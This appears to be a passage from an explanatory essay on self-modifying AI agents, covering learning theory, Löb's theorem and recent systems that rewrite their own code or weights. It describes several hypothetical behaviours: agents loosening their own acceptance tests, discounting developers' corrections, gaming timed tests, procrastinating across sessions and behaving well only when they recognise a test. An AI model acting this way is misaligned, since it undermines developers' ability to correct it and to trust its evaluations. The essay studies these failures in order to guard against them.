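A robot might also harm its future by making a change that improves its results today. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) argue that rewrites which raise an agent's present performance can destroy the conditions it needs to learn reliably. They call this the utility–learning tension. Their 2026 revision, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects the main theorem.

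Suppose the robot has records of ten journeys down a street at different times of day and wants to predict when the street will be blocked. At first it considers only rules that say the street is blocked until a certain time and then clear. It then rewrites itself to allow rules that switch between blocked and clear up to ten times. Some rule of this kind will fit the ten records perfectly, even if the street was blocked at random. The robot's score on its records has improved, but the perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will predict when the street is blocked tomorrow.

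The usual measure of a model class's capacity is its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can fit every possible set of answers. The rules with one switch have a VC dimension of 1, because they can fit either answer for a single time of day but cannot fit "clear" for one time and "blocked" for a later one. The rules with up to ten switches have a VC dimension of 10.

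Capacity determines how far a model's error rate on a sample may be from its true error rate. With *n* examples and a class of VC dimension *K*, the difference is at most about √((*K* + ln(1/*d*))/*n*), multiplied by a constant, except with probability *d*. Taking the constant as 1, *n* as 1,000 and *d* as 5%:

| Capacity *K* | Possible difference in error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 percentage points |
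| 100 | 32 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 100 percentage points |

In the last row, the sample tells the robot nothing it can rely on.

Wang and colleagues pool the models from every model class that an agent could reach through rewrites that raise its utility. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever process generates them, if and only if this pool has finite VC dimension.

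If the dimension is finite, the formula above applies to every model in the pool at once, including the one the agent ends up with. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples *m* there are 2*m* cases that the models can label in every possible way. A sample of *m* leaves at least half of those cases unseen, and the pool contains models that fit the sample but disagree about every unseen case, so no amount of data is enough for every situation.

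The first version of the paper applied the limit to each class separately, which is not enough. A robot that considers only one rule at a time always has a class with a VC dimension of 0. But if it can rewrite itself to hold any rule, the rules it can reach can together fit any data.

Any computer with a fixed amount of memory meets the theorem's condition, because it can hold only finitely many programs. A class needs at least 2ⁿ models to fit every possible set of yes-or-no answers to *n* cases, so a robot with a gigabyte of memory can't exceed a VC dimension of about 8 billion. But a guarantee that requires billions of examples is little use to a robot that makes 50 deliveries a day, so in practice capacity has to be judged against the available data.

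### Would an agent really outgrow its data?

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will expand their capacity without limit. For this to happen, the agent must always have a rewrite available that adds capacity without worsening the fit to the data, and its utility function must include a bonus for capacity itself.

This proof relies heavily on the bonus. An agent rewarded only for fitting its data has no reason to keep growing once the fit is perfect, although by then it may have grown enough to fit noise. Wang and colleagues reply, correctly, that the learning guarantee depends on which models the agent can reach, so an agent without a bonus can also lose the guarantee if nothing limits its capacity. But this shows only that the agent might grow too large for its data.

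Their agent is also short-sighted. It accepts a rewrite when it can prove that the rewrite raises its utility immediately. An agent that cared about next year's predictions and foresaw the damage would have a reason to refuse. As with the robot that stopped delivering on day 67, the problem arises because the agent judges a rewrite by a measure that gives too little weight to later results.

An agent can lose the ability to learn by shrinking as well as by growing. Suppose a road has a million houses, and a robot has to learn the house number at which one delivery zone ends and another begins. This kind of rule has a VC dimension of 1, so a few examples narrow down the boundary. But if the robot moves itself to a chip with eight bits of memory, it can distinguish only 256 possible boundaries, so it can't store the right answer however many examples it sees. Wang and colleagues prove a general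 version of this for any machine with a fixed number of memory states.

### A test with two gates

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two conditions, which they call gates. The agent sets aside some validation data that it does not use for training. A rewrite passes only if it meets both conditions:

- Validation: the new model's error rate on the validation data is lower than the old one's by at least 2*v* + τ. Here *v* is the largest likely difference between measured and true error rates, and τ is the real improvement that developers require.
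- Capacity: the new class of models lies within a family whose VC dimension is at most a cap *K*. Developers fix this family before anyone looks at the validation data.

The factor of two allows for errors in both measurements. Suppose *v* is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the old model's measured error rate is 20%. The new model's measured error rate must then be 15% or lower. Even if the old model's true error rate is 18% and the new one's is 17%, the rewrite still lowers the true error rate by 1 point.

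With high probability, every rewrite that passes reduces the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of rewrites. If the robot starts with a true error rate of 20% and the best model in the permitted family has 5%, it can pass the test at most 15 times. The final model will be nearly as good as the best one in its own class. The first version of the paper claimed this for the whole permitted family, but the revised version drops the claim because the agent might never reach the class that contains the family's best model.

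Most developers of neural networks would object to the capacity gate, because large networks can fit far more than their training data and still often predict well. Wang and colleagues at first suggested a cap proportional to the square root of the number of examples, which could mean a capacity of around 1,000 for a million examples. Taken literally, that cap would exclude most modern networks.

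They originally answered that a system which expands itself hundreds of times accumulates a risk "that no implicit bias can rescue". In their numerical experiment, an agent with no cap on its capacity had a final test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with a cap. They are more careful in the revised paper, where they say that arguing for capacity control does not mean claiming that large models fail. An agent that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it actually gets.

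The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, but a robot that chooses its own routes affects which examples it sees. Developers must also calculate an upper limit on the capacity of the whole system. Wang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this well for an agent that changes its models, tools and learning rules at the same time.

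### Keeping an agent open to correction

In their position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the same reasoning to human correction. They argue that developers who test only an agent's current behaviour will miss rewrites that make the agent harder to correct later. They call an agent teachable if it can still absorb new human information after any series of rewrites it is allowed to make.

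For example, suppose the robot has far more capacity than it needs to learn its developers' corrections. They correct it at 30 addresses for leaving parcels in the rain, and it learns a separate exception for each address. It passes every test at those addresses but leaves a parcel in the rain at the next new one. Or it might change its learning rule to give more weight to customer ratings and less to developers' corrections. Its ratings could then keep rising while corrections had less and less effect. The robot doesn't need a goal of resisting its developers in either case, unlike the realistic agents in an earlier section.

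The position paper adds a third condition to the acceptance test, a learnability floor. Developers would give the rewritten agent a fixed set of corrections, measure how much its behaviour changed on new cases, and reject the rewrite if the change was too small. They could also reserve part of the agent's model for corrections, so that ordinary training could not use it up. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance and compare it to keeping a braking distance.

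Their experiment gives this idea only weak support. They trained a small classifier on artificial data, either stopping at a fixed limit or continuing well beyond it. Accuracy barely differed, at 91.7% with the limit and 91.5% without. The gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058, and the improvement from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044. The researchers report this fall as an 11.8% drop, but the spreads of the two figures, ±0.0039 and ±0.0033, are several times larger than the difference. The experiment also varied only the amount of training, so the classifier never rewrote itself. The researchers call the study a toy and do not present it as evidence about large systems.

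All of these tests work only if the agent cannot change them. Wang and colleagues suggest placing the test outside the agent's reach, for example in separate hardware or with an external approver. Alternatively, any change to the test would have to preserve the same limits. Without either safeguard, a robot could get any rewrite accepted by first loosening the test and then installing the program the original test would have rejected.

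## Can an agent prove that its rewritten program will reason well?

The strictest test an agent could apply before accepting a rewrite is a mathematical proof that the rewrite is an improvement. The "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues described did not need proofs because it could foresee what every successor would do, but an agent built in practice has only the successor's code.

### The Gödel machine

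Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which deals with the world and need not be very good. A proof searcher runs alongside it. If the delivery robot were a Gödel machine, it would work like this:

1. The developers write axioms that describe the robot's hardware, its initial program, its rewards, the cost of each computation, and whatever they know about the town.
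2. The searcher produces a candidate rewrite together with an attempted proof. It can extend the proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every line follows from the axioms.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof has reached a "target theorem", which states that making this rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. If it has, the robot makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

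The target theorem compares making a rewrite now with leaving the program alone and continuing to search. The proof has to account for the chance that the machine will find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its resources and its initial way of searching.

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. One obstacle is writing axioms that describe the machine's environment. This is easy for a chessboard, but no one knows how to describe a town precisely enough to prove that a new route planner will deliver more parcels. Schmidhuber allows the axioms to leave many possible environments open, but the less they rule out, the less the searcher can prove.

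The search also takes too long. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, rather than going through proofs one at a time, because a short program can produce a long proof. If the shortest program that works is 60 bits long, the length of seven to eight characters of text, there are about 10¹⁸ candidates of that length. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 37 years, and each additional bit doubles the time.

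Even with unlimited time, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that it will miss infinitely many. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually prints the right answer and 0 if it never does. To prove that a new program beats the old one, the machine must prove that the old one will never print the right answer, and no proof system can prove all true statements of this kind. Such limits don't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans could not do much without a proof either. I find this unconvincing, since engineers routinely install unproven improvements.

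### Why not simulate the successor?

An agent could instead test the successor's program by running it. This covers only the situations the agent tries, and in the town with 40 junctions, there are about a trillion combinations of clear and blocked junctions. The agent also can't use its own judgement to predict a smarter successor's decisions. For example, a chess program that could predict every move of a stronger program would play as well as the stronger one.

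The agent therefore has to base its trust on general features of how the successor reasons. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and credit it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only on proofs. They wanted an agent that could approve a successor with the same standards as its own, which could then approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor. They found that Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this. The same theorem leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5.

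### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the sentence φ", and □φ for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in T". Löb's theorem states:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can also prove φ itself. This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T believes that whatever it proves is true, and one might expect T to be able to prove the same about any sentence. The proof has five steps:

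1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose ψ is provable. Then T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". T also proves that ψ is provable, because it can check the proof. So T proves φ.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
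4. By assumption, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Combined with step 3, this gives "if ψ is provable, then φ".
5. But that sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove that ψ is provable, and by step 4 it proves φ.

If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then "if φ is provable, then φ" amounts to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

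### How the theorem blocks a harmless rewrite

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) sets out the problem for a simple design. The agent has a safe fallback action. A planner that the agent does not fully trust may suggest another action, but must supply a proof in T that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

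Suppose the delivery robot has this design, with staying in the depot as its fallback. It considers a rewrite that installs a faster planner and changes nothing else, so the successor will check proofs in the same system T. Write φ(*a*) for "action *a* is at least as good as staying in the depot", and *b* for whatever the successor will do. The robot doesn't know what *b* is, but it can try to prove φ(*b*):

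| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T ⊢ either *b* is staying in the depot, or □φ(*b*) | The successor's code allows nothing else |
| 2 | T ⊢ if *b* is staying in the depot, then φ(*b*) | An action is as good as itself |
| 3 | T ⊢ □φ(*a*) → φ(*a*), for every action *a* | The robot needs this to rely on the successor's proofs |
| 4 | T ⊢ φ(*b*) | Lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | T ⊢ φ(*a*), for every action *a* | Line 3 and Löb's theorem |

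The robot needs line 4 to approve the rewrite. But the assumption in line 3 also implies that driving into the trench is at least as good as staying in the depot (line 5). If T proves only true statements, it can't prove line 3, so the robot can't derive line 4. The robot must therefore reject a successor that differs from it only in having a faster planner.

The developers used much the same argument to decide the robot's design was safe, which they could do because they believe T proves only truths. The robot can't repeat their argument, because it accepts only what it can prove in T.

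Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem and a second one. A Gödel machine has to prove that switching to a new program is strictly better than not switching, but it can't rule out that its current proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the machine can't rule out that, if left unmodified, it would find a "proof" in favour of the best possible program. It therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is better than not switching.

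*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a version of Löb's theorem still applies to real programs, which can search only for proofs of limited length. The result concerns a program that plays a game against another program and defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". This program defects against every opponent once it can search for long enough proofs, although Andrew Critch and colleagues had assumed in 2022 that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. It defects because the sentence it tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or you defect". A proof that the program defects would also prove this sentence and so make the program defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

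### The button that nobody presses

Developers could try to remove the obstacle by adding line 3 to T as an axiom, so that the agent always trusts successors that use T. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every statement. Fallenstein and Soares explain in ordinary language what can go wrong when an agent trusts its successors this freely.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can either press the button or wait until the next day. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later, so waiting does no harm. The next day the agent is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

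An agent that accepts only proofs in standard set theory can't use this argument, because it can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. It therefore presses the button today. The same limitation that stops the robot from installing a better planner also keeps this agent from putting off its task forever, so removing the limitation could bring back the paradox.

The agent's argument for waiting works only if having the button pressed later is as good as having it pressed now, which isn't true if the agent discounts the future. But many tasks have no natural discount, and developers who want a repair done eventually may not think to add one.

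### Successors with different proof systems

Löb's theorem applies when the agent and its successor use the same proof system, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered giving the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be standard set theory. T₁ is T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the version of line 3 that the agent needs. But each rewrite uses up one level. A robot that starts at T₇ and rewrites itself every night can't approve another rewrite after a week, and starting at a higher level only postpones this.

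Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only for claims that a finite check would expose if they were false. "The robot never hits a pedestrian" is such a claim, because a single accident would refute it. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not, because however long the button goes unpressed, someone might still press it. The restriction blocks the argument for waiting, but it also means an agent can't use the method to assure itself that its successors will reach a goal that has no deadline. Fallenstein and Soares show that the method works for discounted utility. If one plan is worse than another, the difference must show up after finitely many steps, because the remaining rewards are then too small to make up for it.

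*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes an agent that judges a successor by whether it could lose in fewer steps than the agent itself. The agent accepts itself, modified versions of itself, and any program that ordinary arithmetic proves will never lose. Someone who believes that arithmetic proves only truths can show, one step at a time, that the agent never loses. But that belief has to come from outside the agent. The guarantee also covers only avoiding losses, so an agent could satisfy it without achieving anything.

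### Trust with less than certainty

An agent that accepts high probability instead of proof may avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It can determine its own probabilities to any given precision, but not exactly. Fallenstein later showed that the system faces almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as agents that rely on proofs. According to Demski and colleagues, no computer could run it.

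A program can run logical induction, the method of pricing mathematical sentences like shares that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced. They proved that in the long run its prices satisfy a condition called self-trust:

P(φ is true, and my later price for φ is above *p*) ≳ *p* · P(my later price for φ is above *p*)

Here P is today's price and ≳ means "at least about". Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that next year it will price φ above 0.9. Today's price for "φ is true, and next year's price is above 0.9" should then be at least about 0.45. If the agent repeatedly priced such sentences at 0.30, a trader could buy them and wait. About half would become worthless, and the trader could sell the others for at least 0.9 each, for an average profit of at least 0.15 per sentence. The definition of logical induction rules this out, as it did for the digits of π.

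The agent can therefore rely on its later beliefs without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. But the guarantee covers only the same algorithm after more thinking, so it doesn't extend to a redesigned successor. Demski and colleagues list two difficulties in building a decision-maker on top of logical induction. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for any theory that tells it to act on them. The agent also can't easily reason about its own state of mind, because a sentence listing all its current probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to.

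### Agents that have no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of an agent's preferences rather than proof. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. An agent's properties "tile" if the agent at each moment trusts itself at later moments in this sense.

As the earlier cases with predictors showed, causal and evidential agents often fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, another such case, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A causal or evidential agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, however, it would expect 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 from a successor that pays and nothing from one that doesn't,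 so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Under updateless decision theory, as under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do before the toss, so it pays the $10 and has no such reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues first prove that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it picks its whole policy in a single calculation. They assume that the agent's success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it came to behave that way, which is close to modification-independence. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future decision in advance does no later reasoning that it would need to trust, and no powerful agent could work like that.

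An agent that makes one decision at a time, knowing only that its later decisions will follow the same rule, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

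If Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't happen, the agent again has no strict preference for rewriting itself. The theorem also requires that each rewrite is certain to work and changes the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must be able to judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit this assumption is rather strong. I think it comes close to assuming the trust that the theorem is supposed to explain.

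Demski has since relaxed one of these conditions. According to his *understanding trust project update*, the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* assumes every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. This assumption suits accidental changes, like the Mars rover's collision with a rock. He calls the paper an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous manuscript with no sign of peer review, tries to weaken the chess-move assumption. It argues that if the agent misjudges its later choice by ε, rewriting itself can look at most ε better than the best alternative. As the agent learns, its average error shrinks towards zero. If the proof is correct, this is an advance. But the result concerns long-run averages over repeated decisions, and a single bad rewrite may leave an agent unable to learn from it.

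### Why not test the successor instead?

Engineers could object that they approve software by testing it, not by proving that it will work. They run a new program on many examples, install it if it does well and restore the old version if it fails. For this reason, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent that edits its own code, uses tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. Testing doesn't require axioms about the agent's environment or trust in the rewritten program's reasoning.

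Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This result is stronger than the usual reply that tests cover only the cases tried. For any test that always finishes, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then does badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. Hiding the test from the agent makes this program harder to write, but the test would still be wrong about it. Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem either.

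A time limit does stop this trick, because a program that has to run the whole test first will run out of time. But the test then measures only what the successor does within the limit. Suppose the robot has ten delivery problems to solve, and the test counts those it solves within a minute. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites that would pass every time:

| Program | Solved within a minute | Solved later | Never solved | Test score | True score |
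|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 rewrite | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 rewrites | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 rewrites | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rewrite speeds up one slow solution but makes the robot give up on another problem, so the test score rises while the true score falls by half. This can happen without the robot deceiving anyone. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. An agent can also outgrow its test data, as in the capacity results of Wang and colleagues.

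Demski gives another reason for caution in *Abram Demski*, his research statement for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Observations of an intelligent agent generalise poorly because the agent can break a previously reliable pattern, sometimes on purpose. For example, a robot that recognised the test street might drive carefully only there.

How much this matters depends on how many rewrites an agent makes. For an agent to make a million rewrites with a 99% chance that none is disastrous, its method of approving them can be wrong only about once in 100 million times. To establish this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, developers would have to see about 300 million approved rewrites without a disaster. For an agent that makes ten rewrites under supervision, ordinary testing and a backup copy may be enough.

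A proof covers every case its axioms describe, but its conclusion can still be false if the axioms are wrong about the world. The robot could prove that its new planner never crosses a building site and then drive into one that is missing from its map. Demski asks developers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to their conclusion. He considers it impossible to prove safety from no assumptions. A good argument of this kind could combine a proof that the successor can't alter its own brakes with tests of how well the brakes work.

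### Does the obstacle limit real agents?

Löb's theorem limits an agent only if it insists on proving that its successor's proofs are reliable, using the same proof system as the successor. Nobody has shown that today's AI systems approve changes to themselves in this way, and a language model's developers could not even state the theorem that would have to be proved. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't explain any failure of current systems or prevent them from improving themselves.

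Developers can also avoid this problem in an agent that does act on proofs. If they believe that T proves only truths, they can let the robot install any planner as long as the proof checker stays in place. The robot never has to prove that the checker is reliable, because its developers already trust it. However, the robot can never replace the checker with a better one.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect agents to use it on their own source code whenever they need to be very sure what a successor will do. That seems plausible for small, critical parts such as a shutdown switch, where engineers already use proofs. It is less plausible for a large neural network, because nobody knows how to define good behaviour precisely for one.

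The procrastination paradox may apply more widely, because it requires only that an agent trust its successors and not mind delay. A coding agent that hands its work from one session to the next could put off a tedious repair indefinitely by always leaving it for the next session, when it will be equally capable of doing it. Developers can prevent this by setting a deadline, without solving any problem in logic.

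## What have systems that rewrite themselves shown so far?

Nobody has built an agent that proves each rewrite will help, but several research teams have built agents that rewrite themselves and test the result. Most of these agents run on a language model, and their programs have more parts than the word "program" suggests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, distinguish four:

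- The model: the weights of the neural network.
- The memory: notes on past tasks, which the agent rereads when a similar task comes up.
- The tools: small programs the agent can call, including skills it has written and stored for itself.
- The workflow: the surrounding code, which determines what the model is asked, in what order, and what happens to its answers.

A change to any of these can change what the agent does next. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent that files its notes by a fixed procedure is learning, not modifying itself, because that procedure was part of its policy from the start. This distinction is less useful to developers, who tested the agent with an empty memory and want to know whether it still behaves the same way with a full one.

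### Agents that edit their own code

The best-known system of this kind changes its tools and workflow but leaves the model alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, borrowed from evolution the idea of keeping many variants alive. Their system starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
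2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs in Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Some drop is expected when researchers pick the best of many agents on a short test, because the top scorer is likely to have been lucky. An agent whose true success rate is 31% will typically score 6 or 7 points too high or too low on 50 tasks.

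The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, to attempt a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original code solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original's score, but one evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

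A new agent can join the archive even if it is worse than its parent, so the condition for joining is much laxer than the acceptance tests in earlier sections. This was useful because the line of agents that led to the eventual winner got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before it got better. A test that required improvement every time would have rejected both rewrites. The system can recover from such failures because the parent stays in the archive. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each working agent replaced the one before, a single bad edit made later improvements harder and the system did worse. Most of the theory assumes this kind of replacement.

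The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary this approach. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent which gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting itself. This holds only for programming, since learning to write better poetry, for example, would not help an agent edit its code. The system also uses a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit.

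In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites the whole program, including itself. On the full Polyglot test, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where 1 would mean solving every task. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained about as much, so making the procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding.

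It mattered more elsewhere. In one task the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In another it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
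| Hyperagents, with a fixed editing procedure | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 makes the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and coin-toss answers in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents' results also did not differ statistically significantly from those of the version people had adapted by hand. Still, matching an engineer's adaptation without an engineer's help is a real achievement. In the robot task, the agents practised on rewards for walking forward and then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote a reward that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote one that only made it stand tall.

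The hyperagents wrote a program for tracking scores across generations and a memory for storing conclusions, although nobody had told them how to organise their work. In one entry, the agent noted that its latest version was accepting 94% of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit, and planned stricter criteria.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks, froze the editing procedure and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds these hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original editing procedure made no progress. Transferring only the editing part gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the task gave 0.100. This is good evidence that the editing procedure had improved in a way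 not specific to one task.

This early advantage did not last. When the editing procedure could change and the runs continued for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the inexperienced ones 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The researchers say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the system tested them or chose parents from among them. In early trials, they could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Their rules beat random choice but not the rule people had designed, as The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports.

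### Learning new things and losing old ones

A system can also change the weights of its model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, describes SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training examples and chooses the training settings. An ordinary training algorithm then updates the weights. During development, the model earns a reward for writing examples that help.

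SEAL can absorb a new passage of text this way. But as the model made a series of such edits, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. SEAL's training had not rewarded the model for keeping what it knew, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show the limit of what the method could do.

A system can pass a reasonable-looking acceptance test after every rewrite and still stop improving because it forgets. Suppose a delivery robot learns one new route with every rewrite and forgets 5% of the routes it knew before. If the test checks only whether the robot has learned the new route, every rewrite passes. But the robot can never know more than 20 routes, because at that point each rewrite erases as many as it adds.

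*STABLE* (2025) identifies the lack of any check for lost knowledge as a key limitation of SEAL, and adds a gate that rejects or scales down edits that cause too much forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which the model writes test questions about each passage while the passage is still in its context, then uses them later to check what it has forgotten.

### A model that edits its own weights directly

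In SEAL, a training algorithm changes the model's weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the algorithm and had a model choose the new weights itself. The November 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

The model belongs to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and has 27 billion weights. In each session it gets its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a workspace where it can run code on its own weights. The workspace blocks all the usual training methods. The model can run itself up to 20 times per session, to inspect its internal activity or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Once it settles on an edit, the researchers' software tests the edit on 256 practice problems the model could not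 use, and the model then decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions under these rules. The model withdrew in five of them. In three of those its own tests had rejected everything it tried, and in the other two the final check showed a gain of just 0.2 points. The table shows the three edits it submitted. The last column comes from 490 new problems, on which the unedited model scored 57.2%:

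| Session | Gain in the final check, in points | Score on new problems | Gain on new problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 57.8% | 0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | 6.6 | 61.3% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 63.8% | 6.6 |

The check poorly predicted how much an edit would help. Sessions 1 and 8 had identical check results, yet one session's edit barely helped and the other's helped the most of all. One likely reason is that the check had a much tighter limit on answer length than the final test did.

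The best edit seems to have made the model better at finishing its answers but no better at mathematics. The model often reaches a result and then fails to stop. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it hit the length limit, which counts as a wrong answer. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 33.6% before the edit to 26.1% after it. Calculating from the paper's figures, about 86% of the finished answers were right both before the edit (57.2 out of 66.4) and after it (63.8 out of 73.9). The edit of session 2 shows the same pattern. The repair is still useful, and the model diagnosed the problem itself, but the abstract's phrase "becomes better" could suggest a broader improvement.

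The abstract also states that over eight consecutive sessions the model's accuracy "only rises". But each session began from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. These sessions therefore don't show what happens when a model that has already edited itself does so again, which is the case most of the theory covers.

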